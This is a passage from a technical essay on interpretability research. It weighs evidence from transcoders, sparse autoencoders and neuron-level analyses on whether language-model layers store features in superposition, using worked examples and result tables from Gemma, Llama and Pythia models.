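| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

The main text of the preprint attributes the drop to 30.6% to neuron features, but the appendix shows that this figure is for removing all 87 features. Removing the well-matched features lowers accuracy by 19 percentage points, and removing the other 24 as well lowers it by a further 45. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the 24 to be artefacts of incomplete training because removing them alone has no noticeable effect, but that doesn't fit the further 45-point drop very well. Each group may be able to compensate for the loss of the other, or accuracy may fall steeply once enough of the signal is gone. Only ten of the 24 fire on addition prompts.

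The other case concerns line breaks. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) found families of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent how many characters a line has so far, which helps the model predict where the line will end. To look for similar features in Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and recorded how often each feature fired at each position.

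Of the eight features with the clearest peaks in layer 20, seven had a neuron that was most active at about the same position, though one of the seven resembled its neuron in activity but not in weights. The eighth had a broad activity curve that correlated above 0.7 with the curves of 462 neurons, none of which had a matching encoder direction. Similar activity across positions is therefore weak evidence for a match unless the weights are similar too.

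Neuron features were less common across the whole model. Of the 142 features that passed a looser test for a peak, only 27 (19%) were neuron features, and most of those were in layers 18 to 26. Shabalin and Piotrowski think the test let in too many features without a sharp peak, and they may be right. Most of the clearest line-position features in one layer match neurons, but that may not be true of line-position features in general.

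### The check on sparse autoencoders

All these results are for transcoders, which learn to imitate the layer's computation. An SAE only has to reconstruct a vector, so there is less reason to expect it to learn the layer's neurons. The preprint includes one check, with two TopK SAEs trained from different seeds on the MLP output of layer 22 in Gemma 3 4B. These are the SAEs in which 4.39% of features matched a neuron at a cut-off of 0.5.

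That small group accounts for 19.2% of feature activations, or about 12 of the 64 features that fire on each token. It is also much more stable, with 83.4% of the neuron features in one SAE recurring in the other, compared with 1.20% of the remaining features. About three quarters of all recurring features were neuron features.

The matching neuron is the natural first guess for what drives one of these features, and computing each neuron's contribution to the feature's pre-activation is needed to check it. Suppose the feature's encoder vector has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with the matching neuron's output vector. If that neuron writes a vector of length 4 on some token, it contributes 2 to the pre-activation. Ten other neurons that each write a vector of length 4 with a cosine of 0.1 would together contribute 4. The matching neuron would then be the largest single contributor but supply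 only a third of the neurons' total.

The gap in recurrence may also be smaller for other SAEs. The typical neuron feature fires 14 times as often as the typical feature that matches no neuron, so it gets more training. Both SAEs also use TopK. In TopK transcoders, many of the other features stay close to their random starting directions, which differ between seeds. The JumpReLU transcoder had far more recurring features that matched no neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not train JumpReLU SAEs or examine SAEs on the residual stream, whose features can draw on neurons from many layers.

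## What the neuron lists show about superposition

Researchers often take neuron lists like these as evidence of superposition. Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. The features in the dictionary are ones the model uses.
2. Each feature's vector spreads over many neurons.
3. Those neurons also serve other features.
4. Therefore the layer stores its features in superposition.

Finding that features spread over several neurons, and that neurons serve several features, isn't enough to show superposition. Superposition means having more features than neurons, and this overlap can occur without it. Suppose a layer has two gated neurons and two features, with decoder vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Each feature uses both neurons, but there are still only two features for two neurons. The features are just a rotated set of coordinates, and they don't interfere because they are at right angles.

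The size of the dictionary isn't evidence of superposition, because researchers choose it. Premise 1 therefore has to hold for more features than the layer has neurons. Premise 2 can be weaker than it sounds, since a feature that combines just two neurons can be in superposition.

### Whether the model uses the features

If the features were already in the model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at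 least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features. Two with 131,072 features each, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Many of the unshared features were still easy to describe. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words.

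Each run seems to contain a core of features that most runs find and a remainder that hardly any other run finds. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, and about 35% of a run's features were missing from all eight others. If each run drew a random sample from one large pool of real features, and every feature had a 42% chance of turning up in any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight (0.58 to the eighth power).

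The instability depends partly on the type of SAE. ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs, and longer training also increased the number of shared features. Bricken and colleagues used an L1 penalty, and their Arabic feature had a close counterpart even in a separately trained language model.

A stronger reply is to count only the shared features. In Pythia 160M, these are 42% of the dictionary, or about 13,800 features, while the layer has 3,072 neurons. In Llama 3 8B, they are 30%, or about 39,000 features, compared with 14,336 neurons or 28,672 half-neurons. The shared features alone outnumber the neurons in both models, which is the evidence the four-step argument lacks.

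This evidence isn't conclusive, though. A dictionary can split one thing across several features that all recur, and in Gemma 3 4B the number of recurring TopK transcoder features levelled off near the number of half-neurons.

Some things a model represents may also have no natural number of features. If a layer tracks position along a line of text, a small dictionary might cover the range with eight features and a large one with eighty. The model would use the position, but the number of features would reflect the dictionary's size. Two runs would probably divide the range at different points, so these features should be less common among those that recur across runs.

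Finding the same feature in two SAEs doesn't prove that the model uses it either, because both could pick up a regularity in the activations that later layers don't use. A better test is to remove the feature and see whether the model's predictions change, and the Arabic feature passed it. The evidence is less favourable for whole dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a version of Gemma 3 4B that kept only the most active neurons and corrected their combined output with a trained linear map. The neurons reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately than the transcoders did, yet kept the model's predictions closer to the original. The researchers infer that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly to match the original predictions and the transcoders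 apparently were not.

### Whether noise makes sparse combinations look dense

Nanda counted 92% of features as dense, but he couldn't rule out that the SAE had learned noisy versions of sparser vectors. Shabalin and Piotrowski similarly hypothesize that a transcoder feature's vectors are sparse combinations of neurons plus noise.

Comparing decoder vectors from runs with different seeds gives a rough upper limit on their noise. If two runs each learn the same true direction plus independent noise, and the true direction makes up a share s of each vector's squared length, the cosine between the two vectors is about s. A decoder vector that recurs with a cosine of 0.7 is therefore at most about 30% noise of this kind by squared length, and one that recurs at 0.95 is at most about 5%.

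That is too little to push a feature with only ten neurons below Nanda's 35% cut-off, because those neurons would still account for about 70% of the squared length. Counting neurons only for features that recur would therefore be a good test of premise 2. The limit doesn't apply to noise that both runs share, which could happen if they saw the same data in the same order.

Noise could explain much more for features that don't recur. In a TopK transcoder, the encoder vectors of features that match no neuron had a median cosine of 0.48 with their random starting vectors, so typically about 23% of their squared length still lay along the starting direction. At a cosine of 0.8, that share is 64%. If the rest of such a vector were a combination of four neurons, those four could hold at most 36% of its squared length, and we could easily mistake the vector for a dense one.

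This evidence concerns encoder vectors, while Nanda counted neurons in decoder vectors. Training may determine decoders more tightly than encoders. When Shabalin and Piotrowski changed the training in three ways, the encoders shifted towards the target neurons more readily than the decoders did.

Noise therefore makes the 92% an unreliable guide to how many neurons a typical feature has. It weakens the argument for superposition less, because that argument holds whether features have three or four neurons or three hundred. For the same reason, the finding that about 200 neurons suffice for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B is compatible with superposition.

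### Sharing a neuron with and without superposition

Neuron 489, the best match for the Arabic feature, responds to several languages. Bricken and colleagues point out that this makes sense as a superposition strategy because text is almost always in one language at a time, so the languages rarely interfere.

Here is how two neurons could store three languages.

| Language of the token | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | ReLU(n₁ − n₂) | ReLU(n₂ − n₁) | ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1) |
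|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Russian | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The features in the last three columns each respond to exactly one language, although both neurons are polysemantic. If a token were both Korean and Arabic, both neurons would be at 1, the same as for a Russian token. Such tokens almost never occur, so the model loses little by sharing neurons between languages.

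Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. In the example from the first section, a single on/off neuron gave a lower loss when it fired on two of four situations (about 0.7) than when it fired on one (about 0.8).

The advantage grows with the number of situations. If there are N of them and the neuron fires on m, the average loss is

(m/N) · ln m + ((N − m)/N) · ln(N − m)

With 100 situations and no neuron, the loss is ln 100, or 4.61. A neuron that fires on one situation lowers it to 4.55, and a neuron that fires on 50 lowers it to 3.91. An on/off neuron can be most useful when it fires on half of the situations, even if they are unrelated. An SAE is under less pressure to mix features this way because it is trained on squared error, not next-token prediction.

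The two kinds of sharing differ in whether the rest of the layer distinguishes the situations that activate the shared neuron. In the one-neuron model, two such situations produce exactly the same activations, so no SAE could tell them apart. In the language example, the other neuron's activation differs between them. If an SAE trained on neuron activations has a feature for only one of a neuron's meanings, the layer must contain the information that separates that meaning from the others. The Arabic feature meets this condition because its strong activations are nearly all on Arabic text and its only input is the neurons. Neuron 489 is therefore not ambiguous in the way the neuron in the one-neuron model is.

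But a layer can separate two kinds of text without storing a feature for either. If its inputs differ, its activations usually differ too, and an SAE can use that difference even if later layers don't. This objection concerns premise 1.

The "red" features in Gemma 3 4B come closest to meeting all three premises. They mainly combine neurons 5039 ("red" and "transparent") and 7405 (colours). According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, ablation shows that these two neurons together write a direction that matters for predicting "red".

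The 4,096 strongest activations of neuron 5039 formed separate clusters for "red", transparency, visibility, displaying and a few other meanings. Four transcoder features that fired on more than 50 of these tokens had this neuron as their closest match. Two responded to "red", one to transparency in the sense of openness and fairness, and one to appearance and visibility. The same neuron thus takes part in several features, and other neurons help determine which meaning applies. As with languages, these meanings seldom interfere with each other, because a single token can't be both "red" and "transparent".

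However, the features come from one of the researchers' own TopK transcoders. When they traced the same prompt with Google DeepMind's transcoder, the relevant features in the graph were near-copies of individual neurons, and one had the same mixture of "red" and "transparent". The neurons clearly combine to represent "red", but only one of the two transcoders had a separate feature for the combination on this prompt.

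### Two accounts of how features share neurons

In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose that a feature is a set of neurons, which they call its code. Every neuron in the code computes the same thing. To compute "x₁ and x₂", for example, the network sends both inputs to every neuron in the code, and each neuron calculates ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. They call this feature channel coding. Codes can overlap, so a neuron can belong to several features.

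Suppose feature P is "x₁ and x₂" and uses neurons 1, 2 and 3, while feature Q is "x₃ and x₄" and uses neurons 3, 4 and 5. Neuron 3 receives all four inputs. We can read each feature by averaging the activations of its three neurons.

| Inputs that are 1 | Neurons 1 and 2 | Neuron 3 | Neurons 4 and 5 | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| x₃, x₄ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
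| x₁, x₃ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the last row neither feature should be active, but neuron 3 fires anyway because any two of its inputs are enough to activate it. The error affects only a third of each code, so a threshold of 0.5 removes it. If each code had ten neurons and the two codes shared one, the error would be 0.1.

Longer codes are safer, but a layer can hold fewer of them. A layer of 512 neurons contains 130,816 pairs of neurons. If two codes may share at most one neuron, each pair can appear in at most one code. A code of three neurons contains three pairs, so the layer can hold at most 43,605 such codes. A code of ten neurons contains 45 pairs, which lowers the limit to 2,907, still far more than the number of neurons.

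Adler and colleagues found such codes in small networks with one hidden layer that had learned logical formulas by ordinary training. They classified each weight only as positive, negative or near zero, and found the patterns much more often than in random matrices. As the formulas grew, accuracy broke down when the codes no longer fitted, and the networks didn't seem to have another strategy.

These results show that training can produce superposition of this kind in networks where the researchers knew the features in advance. The evidence doesn't extend to language models. The "red" neurons aren't a good example of a code either. The neurons in a code should all have the same function, but neurons 5039 and 7405 respond to different groups of words.

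The second account concerns two networks that learn the same features but distribute them differently over their neurons. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, measured the effect with soft matching, which pairs the neurons of two networks so that the average correlation is as high as possible. If the networks have different numbers of neurons, soft matching can divide a neuron among several partners.

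Suppose one network has a neuron that combines features 1 and 2 equally, and its best match in the other network combines features 2 and 3 equally. If the features are independent and vary equally, the two neurons have a correlation of 0.5. A neuron that represents a single feature has a correlation of 1/√n with a neuron that combines n features equally, including that one, or 0.58 for three features. Two networks can therefore have identical features and still look only moderately similar when compared neuron by neuron.

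Longon and colleagues trained toy networks to store up to 64 rare features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons, with two random seeds for each size. For the features that both networks learned, almost every neuron's best match in the other network scored below 0.5. They then trained an SAE on each network and matched SAE features instead of neurons. The scores rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, possibly because those two networks had few features in common. Matching SAE features also increased alignment between image-recognition networks trained from different random seeds.

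Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their two language models, where features matched across the models more closely than neurons did. We would expect this if the same features use different neurons in each model.

Even without superposition, we would expect SAE features to match better across networks than neurons do, if each network had as many features as neurons but rotated them differently. The toy networks have more features than neurons because the researchers set the number of features. Nobody knows how many features a real network has, so better matching between SAE features is evidence that features are spread over neurons, but not that there are more features than neurons.

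### Neurons at their strongest activations

If features shared neurons extensively, we would expect neurons to be harder to interpret than SAE features. Ye and colleagues compared the two with SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs. In one test, a language model describes a unit (a neuron or a feature) from examples, then uses the description to predict where the unit is active in new text. Another test measures how well a simple classifier can detect a concept from a few units. One researcher also judged whether 50 neurons and 50 features each had a clear theme, without knowing which were which. The results below are for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B.

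| Units | Description test | Concept test | Clear theme, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.78 | 0.85 | 15 |
| Transcoder features | 0.79 | 0.85 | 27 |
| All neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 14 |
| Only the ten most active neurons per token | 0.77 | 0.77 | 18 |
| Neurons in an untrained model | 0.68 | 0.80 | – |

In the description test, neurons score almost as well as SAE features when only the ten most active neurons on each token are kept. This is evidence that a neuron's strong activations are much easier to interpret than its weak ones. The concept test is less informative, because even an untrained model scored 0.80.

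The ten most active neurons are interpretable, but they account for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE.

SAE features did better than neurons at separating two correlated concepts, such as gender and profession, scoring 0.17 compared with 0.04. Ye and colleagues warn that this measure is highly unstable.

Transcoder features did best in the human rating, mainly because 16 of them responded to surface patterns such as a particular word. In a separate check, at least 20 of the transcoder features with no similar neuron had a clear theme, compared with 9 of 50 neurons with no similar transcoder feature. So some of the features that don't match a neuron are readable, although the model doesn't necessarily use them.

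Shabalin and Piotrowski used a different test, called a sort evaluation. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, is given ten texts that activate unit A and ten that activate unit B, and has to decide which unit another text belongs to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when all the examples came from the strongest activations, but did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range.

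Polysemantic neurons can easily score well on this test. Suppose a neuron responds equally often to three unrelated topics. The chance that none of its ten examples shows the topic of the new text is (2/3)¹⁰, or less than 2%, so the judge could nearly always recognise the topic and answer correctly. A good score therefore shows that a neuron's examples differ from those of other neurons, but the examples may not have one thing in common.

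Neurons also usually outperformed dictionary features when a single unit was used to detect a concept. Across nine pairings of a model and a dictionary, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the best half-neuron beat the best dictionary feature on 70 to 87 of 113 classification tasks, such as recognising sentiment or a language. The best feature did better on 6 to 18 tasks, consistently those that involved detecting a particular pair of words.

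### Word pairs

In a follow-up, Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each pair, they searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the unit that best distinguished the pair from text with only one of the two words. They then checked whether the pair appeared in the text that most strongly activated this unit. It did for 75.6% of the pairs when the unit was a transcoder feature, and for none when it was a neuron.

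A neuron can still respond to a pair that isn't in its top example. If it responded equally to fifty pairs, any given pair would appear in its top example only about 2% of the time. But a result of zero across 1,500 pairs shows that hardly any neuron is dedicated to one of those pairs.

The neurons still contain the information. In the first layer, the best single half-neuron had an average AUC of 0.89, while the best eight together had 0.99, the same as a single transcoder feature. This fits superposition well, since a small group of neurons carries information that none of them carries alone.

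Another possible explanation is that one neuron responds to "security" and another to any word that follows "social". A classifier that adds the two signals would recognise "social security" and reject text with only one of the words, even if the model never combined them. Eight neurons that jointly detect a pair are therefore weaker evidence that the model combines the signals than one transcoder feature might suggest. The transcoder feature may also have combined the two signals in the same way as the classifier.

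The result also depends on how the dictionary was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, one transcoder's features matched the pair in 21.7% of cases and another's in 2.6%, compared with 0.6% for neurons. The two transcoders were about equally good at detecting pairs, but the one with the higher match rate was trained with a Matryoshka objective, which requires smaller subsets of the features, as well as the full set, to reconstruct the output.

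If a shortage of neurons forces word pairs to share them, a layer with more neurons should have more neurons for individual pairs. A preliminary check used Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each token uses one group of neurons that is always active and 8 of 128 other groups, which have 704 neurons each. Neurons in the selected groups matched the pair in 20.1% of cases, compared with 0.9% for those in the always-active group. This difference is in the direction superposition predicts, but selecting groups may also make neurons more specific, since a neuron can fire only on tokens that reach its group.

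### A layer whose original units are known

In all these tests, we don't know for certain which features the model really has. The gated layers that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B don't have this problem, because they have to represent a known set, the original layer's 10,240 neurons.

An imitation layer with 2,560 neurons, a quarter as many as the original, had close copies of only 6.3% of the original neurons. To test whether it represented others through combinations of neurons, the study measured how far the layer's output shifted along an original neuron's output vector when that neuron was among the 32 most active. A neuron counted as represented if the small layer preserved at least 70% of this shift, measured in standard deviations.

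By this test, and with a looser standard for what counts as a copy, the small layer represented about 9% of the original neurons through a similar neuron and another 7% without one. Neuron 4300, which fires on opening brackets, is in the second group. The small layer has a neuron for brackets before citations, but it pushes the output the wrong way along neuron 4300's direction. A neuron that responds to dashes offsets this, with contributions from others that respond to commas, line breaks and digits.

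Neuron 4300 is a clear example of an original neuron that several neurons in the small layer represent jointly, though none of them copies it. But by this measure, the small layer as a whole doesn't meet the definition of superposition, because it represents about 1,600 of the original neurons (16%), fewer than its own 2,560.

A looser measure distinguishes less clearly between the neurons that the small layer represents and those it doesn't. When the researchers predicted the original neurons' activations from those of the small layer, the median share of variance explained was 86% for neurons with a copy, 62% for those represented without one, and 53% for neurons that met neither standard. The small layer may therefore hold partial information about many more neurons than it represents well.
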